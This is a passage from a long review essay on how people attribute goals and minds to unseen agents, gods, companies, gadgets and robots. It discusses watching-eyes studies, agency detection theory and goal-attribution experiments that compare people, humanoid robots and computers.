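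*Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social* lists later studies in other settings, in which people near pictures of eyes left less litter on cafeteria tables, gave more often to a charity bucket and stole fewer bicycles from a campus. Francey and Bergmüller (2012) found in *Images of Eyes Enhance Investments in a Real-Life Public Good* that people spent about twice as long clearing away rubbish when the sign asking them to do it had eyes on it. People noticed the sign more often when it had flowers, so the eyes did not work by drawing attention to it.

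Online experiments gave less support for an effect of eye images. Raihani and Bshary (2012), in *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images*, found that players in a large online dictator game gave more after seeing flowers than after seeing eyes. Saunders, Taylor and Atkinson (2016), in *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations*, found no evidence that several artificial cues of being watched affected how people donated online.

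### Two meta-analyses that seem to disagree

An early meta-analysis by Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013) combined the results of seven dictator-game studies to estimate the effect of images of eyes more precisely than any single study could. The images did not increase the average gift, but they did increase the proportion of people who gave something.

In *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) combined 26 experiments (2,732 people) on how much people gave and 27 experiments (19,512 people) on whether they gave at all. Images of eyes had no significant effect on either.

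Supporters of the effect could answer that it appears only under certain conditions. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Northover accepts that the meta-analyses did not test this, but she points out that the conditions change from study to study. One experiment found an effect on men but not women, and another found it only in people who were not angry. Some researchers found an effect when few people were nearby, and others when many were. Researchers who test enough conditions will find some that seem to matter by chance, so each one needs its own replication.

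Eyes may be better at discouraging bad behaviour than at encouraging generosity. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, combined 15 experiments with 2,035 people and found that eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%. This is a relative reduction, so if 20 people in 100 would otherwise drop litter, about 13 would do so with eyes on display. The estimate rests on a fairly small set of experiments. It doesn't contradict Northover's result, because giving money away and refraining from doing harm are different behaviours.

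Dear and colleagues compare their figure with systematic reviews in which CCTV cameras reduced crime by only 16%. If printed eyes really had a larger effect than cameras, which can record what people do, people would be responding more to the sign of a watcher than to an actual one. This comparison is the closest that research on watching eyes comes to the asymmetry claim. But the two figures come from separate sets of studies, which may have covered different behaviours in different places. A fair test would compare eyes and cameras above the same kind of bicycle rack.

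### Nettle's reply

Because of the null results, some books now cite the coffee-room study as a charming finding that failed to replicate. Nettle, who co-wrote the study, replies in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* that nobody he knows of has tried to repeat it. The tea drinkers did not know they were in an experiment, few real people were around to watch them, and most were paying little to begin with. Players in a typical giving game know that an experimenter is studying them, so a picture of eyes can hardly make them feel much more observed. Many are also already generous, which leaves them little room to give more.

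Nettle says the meta-analysis that critics usually cite left out both the coffee-room study and the field experiments modelled on it. He mentions several of those experiments that found an effect, including one on donations in a Japanese tavern. Nettle is defending his own work, and he admits that he hasn't kept up with the literature. Still, a null result in one setting is weak evidence about another that differs in all the ways he lists.

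A later laboratory study strengthens his argument, although it is also evidence against the effect in giving games. *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* describes a dictator game with 355 players, enough for a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as one in an earlier study. Pictures of eyes didn't change how much players gave. But players whose choices were public didn't give more either, even though they said they felt more observed. If being openly watched doesn't affect generosity in this game, the game is a poor test of whether a picture does.

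Oda (2019), in *Is the Watching-Eye Effect a Fluke?*, raises the related objection that Northover and colleagues included online experiments, in which the researchers could not know who else was in the room with each player. Other people's presence may change the effect. In the tavern experiment, which Oda ran with Ichihashi, the eyes on the collection boxes worked better when fewer customers were nearby, and two other studies of collection boxes had similar results. Oda accepts that the true effect may be small, and the later experiments he lists are mixed. In the two that used collection boxes, eyes increased donations in one and reduced them in the other.

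*How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the most extensive review, collected 216 results from 91 articles on many kinds of behaviour and found a small but significant effect. Eyes raised the odds of the behaviour the researchers were looking for by about a quarter. They shifted measures of degree, such as the size of a gift, by about 0.12 standard deviations. An experiment comparing two groups would need around 2,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Northover's experiments on amounts given averaged 105 people, so it is not surprising that results vary so much between experiments, even if the effect is real.

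Wang and colleagues also compared types of experiment and found no significant difference in their results. This counts somewhat against Nettle's view, although the conditions he lists are narrower than the difference between laboratory and field experiments. Directly replicating the coffee-room study in many more rooms would be more informative than running another giving game.

This dispute matters less to the asymmetry claim than the amount of debate suggests. Even a large, reliable effect would show only that eyes change how people behave near them, not that people attribute goals to whatever has the eyes.

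### From ratings of mind to goals

The first step of the argument is that people attribute goals largely from visible cues. Experiments on faces support a related claim, that a face raises ratings of life, thought and feeling. Few of them measure what people think the thing with the face is trying to do. In Auckland, the robot announced its purpose on every visit, whatever was on its screen. If the researchers had asked people what it was trying to do, nearly everyone would probably have given the same answer all three times. A face could matter more when a machine's purpose is unclear, but researchers would have to make the purpose unclear to test this.

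Software can have these cues, contrary to the second step. The face in Auckland was software, an animated head that could have run on any screen, and Broadbent and colleagues suggest testing the same faces on ordinary computers.

The robot in Auckland ran the same script with all three screen displays. Moving lips might help it communicate, but changing the picture on the screen could not have made it more able to think or feel pain, so at least some of the ratings must have been wrong. The third step would require that people underrated the robot when it had no face, and the experiment can't show that without an independent measure of how much mind the robot had.

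## How people attribute goals to agents they cannot see

The robot in Auckland still had a body when its screen showed only words. Gods, ghosts and companies have no face to look at, yet people describe them as wanting things and making plans. If people needed a face or a body to recognise a goal, they should overlook these agents most often. These agents are therefore a good test of one half of the argument's third step, the claim that people attribute too few goals to software.

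### Better safe than sorry

The best-known explanation of belief in unseen agents is that people tend to mistake ambiguous things for humanlike agents. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed in 1980 that religion is a by-product of this tendency. He thinks people first try to interpret whatever they encounter as humanlike, because other people matter most to them. He described perception as a bet on "the spider, not the thread; the burglar, not the wind" (quoted in Andersen, 2019, *Predictive coding in agency detection*).

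The psychologist Justin Barrett named the supposed mechanism the hypersensitive (later hyperactive) agency detection device. Guthrie thinks the bias is at work almost everywhere, but Barrett expects more false alarms when people are hunting or fear that something is hunting them. According to Van Leeuwen and van Elk's *Seeking the supernatural*, Barrett first described the device as detecting agents, meaning creatures that move themselves and pursue goals. By 2008, he and his co-author Lanman had widened the description to include signs of agency. A curtain that moves unexpectedly can set off the device, and the person then infers who moved it and why. They might conclude that a dead grandfather is visiting on the anniversary of his death. The wider version is more relevant to background software, which people could detect only through its effects.

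Both accounts justify the false alarms by how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a walker hears a rustle in the grass, and a predator made it with probability *p*. If she runs and nothing was there, the false alarm does her harm *F*. If she stays and a predator was there, the miss does her harm *M*. In this simple version, correct choices do her no harm.

Running has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, since she pays *F* only when there is no predator. Staying has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Running is the cheaper choice when

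*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally bad, she should run only when a predator is more likely than not. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 99, she should run whenever the probability of a predator is above 1%. At a probability of 2%, her expected loss is 1.98 if she stays and 0.98 if she runs, so she does better to run, even though 98 of every 100 such rustles are only the wind.

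In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses the same reasoning to explain why the body's defences, such as pain, vomiting and anxiety, so often seem excessive. He also points out that better information allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety. For example, a walker who can see over the grass doesn't have to run when only the wind is moving it.

### Acting on an alarm without believing it

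The formula shows when to act as if an agent were present, but it doesn't show that anyone should believe in one. A bank customer who finds an unfamiliar £2 charge on her statement may ring the bank straight away, because the call takes little effort and a thief with her card details could empty the account. She can do this even if she thinks she probably just forgot buying a coffee.

A mind could become this cautious in two ways. It could correctly estimate the probability that an agent is present and act even when that probability is low, or it could overestimate the probability. Only overestimating would lead people to believe in many agents that don't exist, and we can't tell which way human minds work from the harm that errors cause.

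The losses from false alarms aren't always small, either. Andersen asks how a device active enough to make people perceive agents that aren't there could also be accurate enough for them to hunt large animals together. In the formula, raising the loss from a false alarm to 25 and lowering the loss from a miss to 75 moves the threshold from 1% to 25%. Using the theory to predict how often people should be wrong therefore requires specifying what the losses were and who bore them.

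Van Leeuwen and van Elk point out that people can have an impression without believing it. Someone who sees a rubber snake flying at her may flinch even though she knows it is rubber. Similarly, a walker can suddenly feel that somebody is there and dismiss the feeling a second later.

### From a fright in the woods to a god

Even if people often had false alarms, these would explain little about the gods they believe in. A feeling of presence in a dark forest carries little information. Van Leeuwen and van Elk ask why someone who has this feeling should conclude that he has met a god rather than a person or a monkey, which he already believes in. They also point out that many people in Nahuatl culture believed in a feathered snake god over several centuries, which would be a strange coincidence if each of them had come to that belief through private frights.

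Experiments have given the theory little support. If detecting agents encourages belief in gods, prompting people to think of agents should make them more religious, at least briefly. Van Leeuwen and van Elk describe a study by Rutjens in which people filled in a questionnaire about religion beside either a pair of eyes or a geometrical figure. Those who saw the eyes tended to report slightly less religious belief. Jong ran four studies with eyes or face-like objects, and none showed an effect. Van Elk and other colleagues tested the reverse by showing people words such as "God" and "angel" before asking them to spot walking figures or faces in noisy pictures. The words did not produce more false detections.

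These null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because brief prompts may be too weak to shift a lifelong belief, and Van Leeuwen and van Elk themselves doubt that such methods are reliable. Studies that compare believers in the paranormal with sceptics avoid this problem, and some find that believers see more faces in objects and more intention in randomly moving dots. But belief in the paranormal could make people more ready to report faces or intention, so the correlation can't show that the false detections came first.

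Upbringing predicts religious belief far better than autistic traits do, which researchers had used as a sign of difficulty in reading other people's minds. Having religious parents who visibly act on their faith makes a person considerably more likely to believe. Autistic traits explained almost none of the variation in belief in a large American and Dutch sample.

Van Leeuwen and van Elk therefore reverse the order of events in the theory. In their model, people first learn from their culture that a god exists and then look for situations, such as kneeling in a dim cathedral, that are likely to make them feel a presence. The feeling supports a personal belief, such as "Mary was listening to me", but the person already held the general belief in Mary. False alarms could still influence which personal beliefs people form.

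The founders of agency detection theory now present it cautiously. *The cognitive science of religion* (White, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a history of the field, lists the agency detection device among theories that researchers have contested, falsified, supported or revised.

### Expectations in the fog

Andersen offers a rival account of the false alarms. He thinks the brain relies on its expectations when its senses are unreliable, and has no special bias towards agents. His account uses Bayes' rule, under which the probability of an explanation given some evidence is proportional to how well the explanation predicts the evidence multiplied by how probable the explanation was beforehand.

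In thick fog, a dark shape fits "deer" about as well as it fits "bush", so what a visitor sees depends on the prior probabilities. If a guide has told her the wood is full of deer, she is likely to see a deer. Andersen gives the example of a person whose shoe bumps into something at night. The person would probably experience the object as a snake in a snake pit and as a stone in a quarry. On this account, people can make the same kind of mistake about anything they expect. Andersen suggests asking people to look for tumbleweed in a virtual landscape that contains none. In fog, they should mistakenly see tumbleweed as readily as they mistakenly see people, whereas a device that detects only agents should not lead them to see tumbleweed.

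Andersen draws support from experiments in which people classify pictures of faces and houses hidden in visual noise. If the mind assumes an agent is present when it is unsure, people should answer "face" more often as the noise increases, but they don't. Andersen explains that the participants were shown equal numbers of faces and houses, so they had no reason to expect more faces.

This is good evidence against Guthrie's version, in which people try a human model first in all circumstances. It is weaker evidence against a version in which the bias depends on how much harm each error does. In a laboratory, calling a house a face does no more harm than calling a face a house, so the threshold is 50%, at which the formula predicts no bias.

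Experiments with the "God helmet" also show how much expectation can affect what people experience. The neuroscientist Michael Persinger claimed that weak magnetic fields from the helmet could make 80% of people feel that somebody was present. Andersen reports that Granqvist and colleagues borrowed the equipment from Persinger's laboratory and tested it without telling participants or the staff running the sessions whether it was on. Some people had unusual experiences, but they were just as common with the helmet off as with it on. Participants' suggestibility predicted what they reported, but the magnetic field did not.

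Andersen and other colleagues later tested the effect of expectations directly in a virtual forest with no living things in it. People who expected to meet many beings there reported many more than people who expected few. Making the forest harder to see also increased false detections, though by much less.

### Does danger lower the threshold?

That experiment changed how probable an agent seemed. To test the formula for costs, researchers have to keep the probability the same and change how much harm a miss would do. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) tried to do this in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*. Czech and Slovak adults explored a foggy virtual forest for five minutes and pressed a button whenever they thought they detected a being. The researchers told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral, but told both the same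 thing about how many to expect. The forest had no beings in it.

Among the 199 people in the final sample, those expecting hostile beings made 4.89 false detections on average, compared with 3.08 for the others. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .060), but a separate test could not rule out an effect large enough to matter, so the study doesn't settle whether expecting hostile beings increases false detections. People who reported more anxiety also made more false detections, but hearing footsteps in the fog may have made them anxious.

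The threat was also rather mild. A hostile being in a virtual forest can't hurt anyone, and participants faced no penalty for failing to press the button, so the real consequences were the same in both groups. The instructions did raise reported anxiety, which suggests that people felt somewhat threatened, but perhaps less than someone walking on a real path at night.

Most reports of an agent came from sounds, and some participants had mistaken their own virtual body's footsteps for those of someone following them. Participants told about hostile beings imagined predators and a "slenderman", while those in the neutral group imagined forest fairies. The cue was often the same, and what participants had heard beforehand seems to have shaped the character of the agent they imagined, much as viewers of Heider and Simmel's reversed film chose goals to fit a character. False detections did not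 correlate with any measure of religious belief, but few participants were religious, which would have made a correlation hard to find.

### Spiritual experiences and the hidden wolf

In *Chasing the supernatural* (Bai, Weisman and colleagues, 2025), participants steered the "sheep" in a chasing task and completed two questionnaires about spiritual and other unusual experiences, such as sensing a presence.

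People who sense spirits were worse at spotting the "wolf", the pursuer among the distractors, and got caught more often. Differences in age, education and general religious belief did not explain the result. Bai and colleagues suggest that these people see agency even in the distractors, so the real pursuer stands out less.

People can do badly at this task for reasons other than seeing wolves everywhere. A person with a low threshold for detecting pursuers, but normal eyesight and attention, would make more false detections and miss fewer real pursuers. Being caught more often suggests that a person is worse at telling wolves from distractors, which might come from slower reactions or wandering attention. A better test would ask people to point at each disc they think is chasing them, and count the wrong choices.

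A follow-up also raises doubts about whether the link involves agents at all. In *From grids to gods*, Bai, Ongchoco and colleagues (2026) found that spiritual experiences are also related to seeing structure in plain grids, which contain no agents. People who report such experiences may be more inclined to see patterns of many kinds, or may use their attention differently.

Both studies are conference abstracts, and neither measured what goals people attribute to gods. In the 2025 study, though, the participants who reported the most spiritual presences were the least able to escape the pursuer on the screen. This counts against the view that being quick to imagine agents keeps people safe from real ones.

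### God, a robot and a person

If the lack of a body makes people attribute less of a mind to an agent, they might see it as less able to plan, less able to feel, or both.

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked website visitors to compare 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included adults, a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot with a movable face. Each survey dealt with one question, such as which character was more able to feel pain. They analysed 2,399 completed surveys covering 18 mental capacities.

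They then used factor analysis, which groups capacities whose ratings rise and fall together across characters. Two groups accounted for nearly all the variation. One, which they called Experience, contained hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others. The other, Agency, contained self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought.

The adults scored high on both agency and experience. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Kismet scored low on experience and far below both God and the adults on agency. People therefore attributed much less agency to a robot with eyes, ears and a mouth than to a being with no visible body, the opposite of what someone would predict from the first step of the argument alone.

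The comparison with Kismet is unfair, though, because the description people read of the robot didn't say that it plans anything. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) reprints the descriptions. Kismet was described as a sociable robot that picks up social signals and responds with its gaze, posture and babbling. God was introduced as someone many people regard as the creator of the universe and the ultimate source of knowledge, power and love, and respondents were asked to go by their own beliefs. Those with stronger religious beliefs also attributed more agency to God than other respondents did. So the survey shows that people can attribute a great deal of agency to something invisible once a description or a tradition has told them about it, but not whether they would have inferred that agency from events.

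The Agency score is also only a rough measure of how far people attribute goals to an agent. The survey defined planning as the ability to make plans and work towards a goal, which is close to what goal attribution requires. But self-control, morality and memory were more closely tied to the Agency dimension than planning was, and planning was also substantially linked to Experience. God's high score could therefore partly reflect a belief that God can tell right from wrong.

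The two dimensions, agency and experience, predicted different moral judgements. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, the answers followed agency closely (a correlation of 0.82) and experience only weakly. When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the answers followed experience (0.85). People could therefore give plenty of blame but little sympathy to something they regard as able to plan but unable to feel.

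### Body, heart and mind

Thirteen characters is a small set, and they differ in obvious ways. Weisman, Dweck and Markman object that two dimensions may describe how people tell dogs, robots and God apart without describing how people divide up mental life. In their abstract, reprinted by MindBlog (2017), they report four large studies and propose three groups of capacities: body, heart and mind. Roughly, body covers physical sensations such as hunger, heart covers emotions and social feelings, and mind covers perceiving and thinking.

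The distinction between bodily feelings and emotions is useful for an unseen agent. The 2007 survey grouped hunger with embarrassment, so a character rated low on one was likely to be rated low on the other. Yet believers readily say that God is angry or loving, while few imagine that God gets hungry. People might think that an agent without a body cannot feel hunger or pain but can feel pride and anger. If so, "low experience" is too coarse a description.

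The disagreement matters less for planning, which is not a bodily capacity in either scheme. In both, people can attribute thought to something while denying that it has bodily sensations.

### Bare shoulders and Acme Corp.

God is an unusual case, and the survey only compared ready-made characters. In *More Than a Body*, Gray, Knobe and colleagues (2011) instead varied how much attention people paid to the same person's body. In some experiments, people saw either a revealing photograph or one that showed less of the body. In another, the instructions directed attention to the person's physical characteristics.

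Focusing on someone's body led people to rate that person lower on agency, such as self-control, and higher on experience, such as emotion and sensation. They also considered the person less responsible for wrongdoing and more sensitive to harm. These results suggest that people who focus on a body see a different kind of mind, with more feeling and less control, whereas earlier theories held that they see less of a mind.

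If this applied to machines, a humanoid body might make a robot seem more able to feel pain but no better at planning, and perhaps even worse at it. This is speculative, because everyone in the photographs had a body and a human mind, and the people looking at them knew it. Paying less attention to a person's shoulders is also very different from having no body to look at. In addition, designers rarely build humanoid robots to resemble people in revealing photographs.

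Companies are a closer match for software, since nobody can meet one in person. In *Intuitions About Consciousness* (2008), the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about a company sounded. People accepted sentences in which Acme Corp. intended or wanted something, such as to release a new product, but found it odd to say that the company was experiencing joy or feeling pain.

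One possible objection is that "Acme intends to release a new product" is only shorthand for what its managers intend. But managers have feelings too, so "Acme is feeling pain" should sound just as acceptable as shorthand for the managers' misery, and it doesn't. The shorthand account must therefore explain why it works for plans but not for feelings. One possible reason is that a company's plans are often joint decisions that no single manager made, whereas each manager feels her own misery.

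A company is an imperfect stand-in for a program because it is made of people who have goals, and it announces many of those goals in press releases and advertisements. A program that sets prices overnight usually comes with no such announcements. Knobe and Prinz also stated the goal in each sentence and asked participants whether the sentence sounded right, so participants did not have to work out the goal themselves.

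### Gadgets that misbehave

Most of the people in the studies described so far learned about an unseen agent from someone else. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of when people will see something as humanlike without anyone suggesting it.

Three factors affect how readily people attribute human traits such as goals to nonhuman agents. The first is how easily knowledge about people comes to mind. People know far more about being human than about being a bat or a thermostat, so they use what they know. A humanlike face or movement makes this more likely. The second is people's wish to understand and predict what happens around them, called effectance motivation. The third is the wish for company, which should make lonely people more inclined to treat a pet or a gadget as a friend.

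Only the knowledge factor depends on how the thing looks. Somebody who badly needs to predict what a faceless machine will do, or who has nobody else to talk to, could still attribute a mind to it. The theory therefore gives a reason to doubt that visible cues account for most attributions of mind, though it includes no estimate of how much each factor contributes.

In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested whether the wish to predict things leads people to attribute minds to them. People whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the machines seemed to have minds of their own. This correlation could arise because people who think of their computers as wilful also remember more faults, so the researchers also showed people gadgets described as either predictable or unpredictable. People attributed more mind to the unpredictable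 ones. They also attributed more mind to something when they had a stronger incentive to master it. In the last study, thinking of an object in human terms made it seem easier to understand and predict.

A computer has no face whether it is working or frozen, so its looks can't explain why its owner suddenly thinks it is being stubborn. These experiments are the clearest evidence here that people can attribute a mind to a machine because of how it behaves, even if it has no face or living body. They support half of the objection to the third step of the argument, since people evidently can see purposes in ordinary software.

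But they also suggest that people see those purposes in the wrong places. A frozen screen usually has no goal behind it. If attributions are judged by how well they predict behavior, "it's doing this to annoy me" is an over-attribution unless it helps the owner predict when the screen will freeze next. Feeling that they understand the computer doesn't show that the explanation helps them do this.

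Asking whether a machine has "a mind of its own" also does not distinguish between two kinds of unpredictability. A chess program's next move may surprise its opponent even though she can safely predict that it will try to win, whereas a faulty printer may surprise its owner in every respect. People who judge by surprise alone could credit both machines with equally strong wills.

People could also make the opposite mistake and overlook a goal that exists. The shipping program from the start of this discussion finds a new route whenever one closes, so the parcels keep arriving on Friday. These steady results are the best evidence of its goal, but they also remove the surprise that led people to attribute minds to gadgets. No experiment described here has tested this, and people might see purpose in the punctual deliveries if someone pointed out the obstacles.

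### What a missing body costs, and what has to be noticed

The evidence suggests that when an entity has no visible body, people attribute less experience to it, and that this reduction is larger than any reduction in the agency they attribute. People think that God can plan and say that companies have intentions, but they are much more reluctant to attribute feelings to either. Drawing attention to a person's body leads people to rate that person as more capable of feeling and less capable of self-control. None of these results comes from studies of background software, and each has a flaw, but the flaws differ enough that the agreement between the results gives the conclusion some support.

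This counts against a simple version of the third step, in which people attribute too few goals to software because they can't see it. People who hear that a program is trying to sell a large holding have little reason to doubt it just because the program has no face. They would probably hesitate only if they also heard that the program was enjoying itself.

People who have heard nothing about the program must notice some effect, even one as slight as a footstep in the fog, and have a reason to think an agent caused it before they can infer that the program is there. That reason can come from a prior expectation, as it did for people who had heard that a forest was full of beings, or from surprise, as it did for owners of faulty computers. People might require less evidence when missing an agent would be more harmful, but the virtual-forest study left this unsettled. Even if they do require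 less, they can't infer an agent from an event they don't notice.

People may not attribute any goal to software that runs in the background. A trading program's orders show up as a small change in price, and prices change all day. Someone who notices the change can explain it by a news story or by other traders, and may not know that a program could be involved. To infer the program's goal, she would need to see a pattern across many trades, such as repeated small sales that stop when the price falls and resume when it recovers. That pattern is in the trading record, but she sees only the current price.

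## Humanoid robots, computers and chatbots compared

An experimenter can find out what goal people attribute to a machine by telling them what it has just done and asking what it will do next. This is more informative than asking whether the machine "has goals", because, as Vanderbilt University's *Concepts About Agency* points out, people may mean something different by the word when they talk about a computer than when they talk about a person. If the third step of the argument is right, people should expect much more goal-directed behaviour from a humanoid robot than from a computer without a face.

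### The same toy or the same place

Suppose a toy duck and a toy truck are on a grid, and a machine reaches for the duck. Someone then swaps the toys. If the machine's goal was to get the duck, it should reach for the duck in its new place, but if it was only repeating a movement, it should reach to the old place, where the truck is now. Both explanations fit the first reach, so people have to choose between them only after the swap.

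The psychologist Woodward had used this method with babies, who watched a hand reach for one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, the babies looked longer when the hand went to the old place and took the other toy, which suggests they had expected the hand to follow the first toy. They had no such expectation when a rod replaced the hand.

In 2006, Levin, Saylor and colleagues, in *Thinking About Thinking in Computers, Robots, and People*, gave 33 adults six similar problems. Eleven made predictions about a young man called John, and 12 about OSCAR, a robot that looked mechanical but had a head, arms and legs. The other 10 made predictions about a computer with a camera and a lifting device. In one problem, a person throws balls into a basket and John, the robot or the computer repeats each throw. Participants had to say whether the imitator would copy a miss or get the ball into the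 basket.

People gave the goal-directed answer 59% of the time for John, 45% for the robot and 38% for the computer. The difference between John and the computer was statistically significant, but the robot did not differ significantly from either. With so few people judging each one, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Levin and colleagues also used more intentional language for John and the robot, and more passive, mechanical language for the computer. The robot's seven-point lead over the computer could therefore come from the wording rather than from its head and arms.

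The robot's average of 45% is also misleading, because its score did not fall between the other two in any problem. People expected less goal-directed behaviour from the robot than from the computer in some problems, and more than from John in others. Levin and colleagues suggest that people had no settled idea of how robots work and decided case by case.

The answers about John show a limitation of the method. Hardly anybody doubts that a young man has goals, yet 41% of the answers about him predicted that he would reach to the old place, the supposedly mechanical answer. People who gave this answer may have thought he had been told to clear that square, which is also a goal. A location answer therefore shows only that people did not attribute one particular goal, wanting that object.

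The method worked better in two later experiments, reported in *Conceptual Change in Beliefs About Agency* (Levin, Steger and colleagues, 2011). Each participant now answered four problems about all three agents. Among 37 students, 90% of the predictions about the person were goal-directed, compared with 44% for a robot and 34% for a computer. Among 36 others, who had not watched any robot beforehand, the figures were 83%, 27% and 25%. The robot and the computer did not differ significantly in either experiment. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so the second group seem to have expected both machines to act according to location or appearance.

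The robots in the first of these experiments had wheels and a camera but no humanlike body, so the result is weak evidence about humanoids and better evidence about how descriptions affect people's predictions. Before making their predictions, half the students watched a video in which a researcher called the robot curious and said it was developing its own goals. The others heard about an identical robot that processed data from its cameras. In the first group, the robot scored 47% and the computer 28%, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the second, both scored 40%. Most of the first group's gap therefore came from the computer's lower score, not the robot's higher one. Hearing about a robot with goals may have made an ordinary computer look more mechanical by comparison, although groups of 18 and 19 are too small to be sure.

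In a separate experiment in the 2006 paper, students also treated a robot as more like a computer than a person. Twenty-three students learned invented facts about how either John's brain or a personal computer handles information, then said what else each fact applied to. They extended 52% of the facts about the computer to a robot, but only 37% of the facts about John. For half the students, the robot had a humanlike name and the "goal" of working productively with people, and for the rest it was an industrial machine, but this made little consistent difference.

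### Watching a robot choose

The clearest test with a humanoid robot is a series of experiments in *Tests of Concepts About Different Kinds of Minds* (Levin, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2013). According to the summary in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024), neither a human form nor simple humanlike reaching led people to expect more goal-directed behaviour from the robot. They did so only after paying close attention to a robot choosing repeatedly between two objects.

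This result counts against the third step as it stands. If a humanoid body by itself made people see too many goals, these participants should have treated the robot differently from the computer at the start. They didn't, but behaviour that looked like a preference changed their predictions. The babies who watched a circle jump a barrier also relied on behaviour, though they needed much less prompting.

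A weaker version of the asymmetry claim could still be true, because people can watch a robot's choices more easily than a program's. To test whether the robot's body matters, researchers would have to show people a faceless program making the same series of choices, perhaps as a highlighted list on a screen. If people then expected as much of the program as of the robot, that would suggest the asymmetry comes from being able to watch the choices rather than from the body.

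Baker, Levin and colleagues call this pattern "selective attribution". In their view, people often start by drawing a sharp line between living agents and machines, and attribute more to a machine only when they have a reason. In the three-factor theory of Epley and colleagues, people start with what they know about humans and correct themselves later. The two accounts lead to different predictions about quick answers. If people begin by treating machines as human, their quick answers should attribute more to machines than their slower ones.

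Levin, Saylor and Lynn (2010), in *Distinguishing first-line defaults and second-line conceptualization in reasoning*, found the opposite. People who answered quickly separated humans from machines more sharply than people who took their time. Baker and colleagues conclude that in some contexts more thought leads people to anthropomorphise technology more. But according to the 2010 abstract, deliberation changed people's predictions about the human. The gap could have narrowed because slower participants expected less of the person, not more of the machines. The researchers also did not assign people to answer quickly or slowly, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

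Experience with a machine can also make people attribute less to it. In one study that Baker and colleagues describe, people worked with a robot in a mock chemical accident, moving among pretend victims and reporting on their condition by radio. The robot could not perceive anything around it. The more uneasy and inconsistent participants felt about their answers afterwards, the fewer intentional predictions they made about computers. When 122 people watched a short online video of a robot whose behaviour was ambiguous, those who felt more of this unease and inconsistency attributed more mind to it. Both results are correlations, but they fit the idea that people adjust their view of a machine as they learn what it can do.

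### A person and a robot in the same kitchen

A Swedish experiment seems to contradict this. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, showed 90 students pictures of someone called Ellis in a kitchen, with a sentence under each picture. Ellis mops the floor, makes a fantastic cake, burns the cake or lies about having cooked the dinner. Ellis was a woman for 47 students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. On a seven-point scale, the students rated the behaviour as about equally intentional, averaging 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot.

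The captions explain much of the difference from Levin's results. Ellis can't lie without intending to deceive someone, so anyone who accepts the caption has already accepted that Ellis has an intention. Levin's participants had to infer the goal themselves, and they usually didn't infer one for a machine. Together, the experiments suggest that people accept a goal that someone else attributes to a robot but don't readily infer one themselves.

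The students could have given the robot a high rating without believing that it really had intentions. They could have been agnostic, or they could have treated its intentions as fictional, as viewers treat Donald Duck's anger in an example from Thellman and colleagues. Datteri calls this second attitude fictionalism. The students may also have judged the robot by a different standard, calling an action "completely intentional" for a robot. Each student saw only one version of Ellis, so their ratings don't show whether the standard changed.

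The students did treat the robot differently when something went wrong, but the paper contradicts itself about how. According to its results section, three of the four undesirable behaviours seemed less intentional in the robot; according to its discussion, they seemed more intentional. The averages support the discussion. The woman and the robot had equal overall averages, but the woman scored higher on the desirable behaviours (5.40 compared with 5.00), so the robot must have scored higher on the undesirable ones (about 3.3 compared with 2.9). Ratings of whether a conscious goal explained the behaviour also support the discussion. For the burnt cake they averaged 1.4 for the woman and 2.3 for the robot, and for a broken glass 1.6 and 2.5.

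Thellman and colleagues suggest that people see humanoids as more inclined than humans to do undesirable things on purpose. That would support the asymmetry claim, because people would be seeing bad intentions in robots where there are only accidents. But 2.3 out of 7 is a low rating. The students could also have been less sure about the robot, which would move both high and low average ratings towards the middle of the scale. The fantastic cake fits this explanation, since its goal rating was 6.4 for the woman and 5.8 for the robot. The students also agreed with one another less about the robot than about the woman. Or people may think a robot does whatever its programmers told it to, which would make a burnt cake look less like an accident.

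### Cars and lawnmowers

The kitchen experiment didn't include a faceless machine, so it can't show whether the robot's humanlike body mattered. Thellman and colleagues describe reasons for expecting either result. Some brain areas respond most strongly to another person's mouth movements, less to a monkey's, and least to a dog's. If people understand actions best when the body resembles their own, they should find a humanoid easier to interpret than an automated car or a robotic lawnmower. But people also attribute goals to Heider and Simmel's triangles, which suggests that the body hardly matters.

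A driverless car is a good case for separating the effect of a humanlike body from that of visible behaviour. It has no face or limbs, but people can see it slow down for a pedestrian or pull out to pass a parked van. If people explain those manoeuvres by goals as readily as they explain a humanoid's, visible behaviour is enough. If they use goals much more often for the humanoid, its body also matters. A fair comparison would need captions that leave out the goal, such as "the car moves to the left", because "the car overtakes the van" already implies one.

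People would also need to distinguish the car from whoever is responsible for it. A passenger chose the destination, and engineers decided how the car should behave around pedestrians. Someone who says the car "wants to turn right" might be attributing the goal to the car, the passenger or the engineers. A humanoid robot raises the same problem, but its face gives people a single character to attribute the goal to.

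### Does the robot want the ball?

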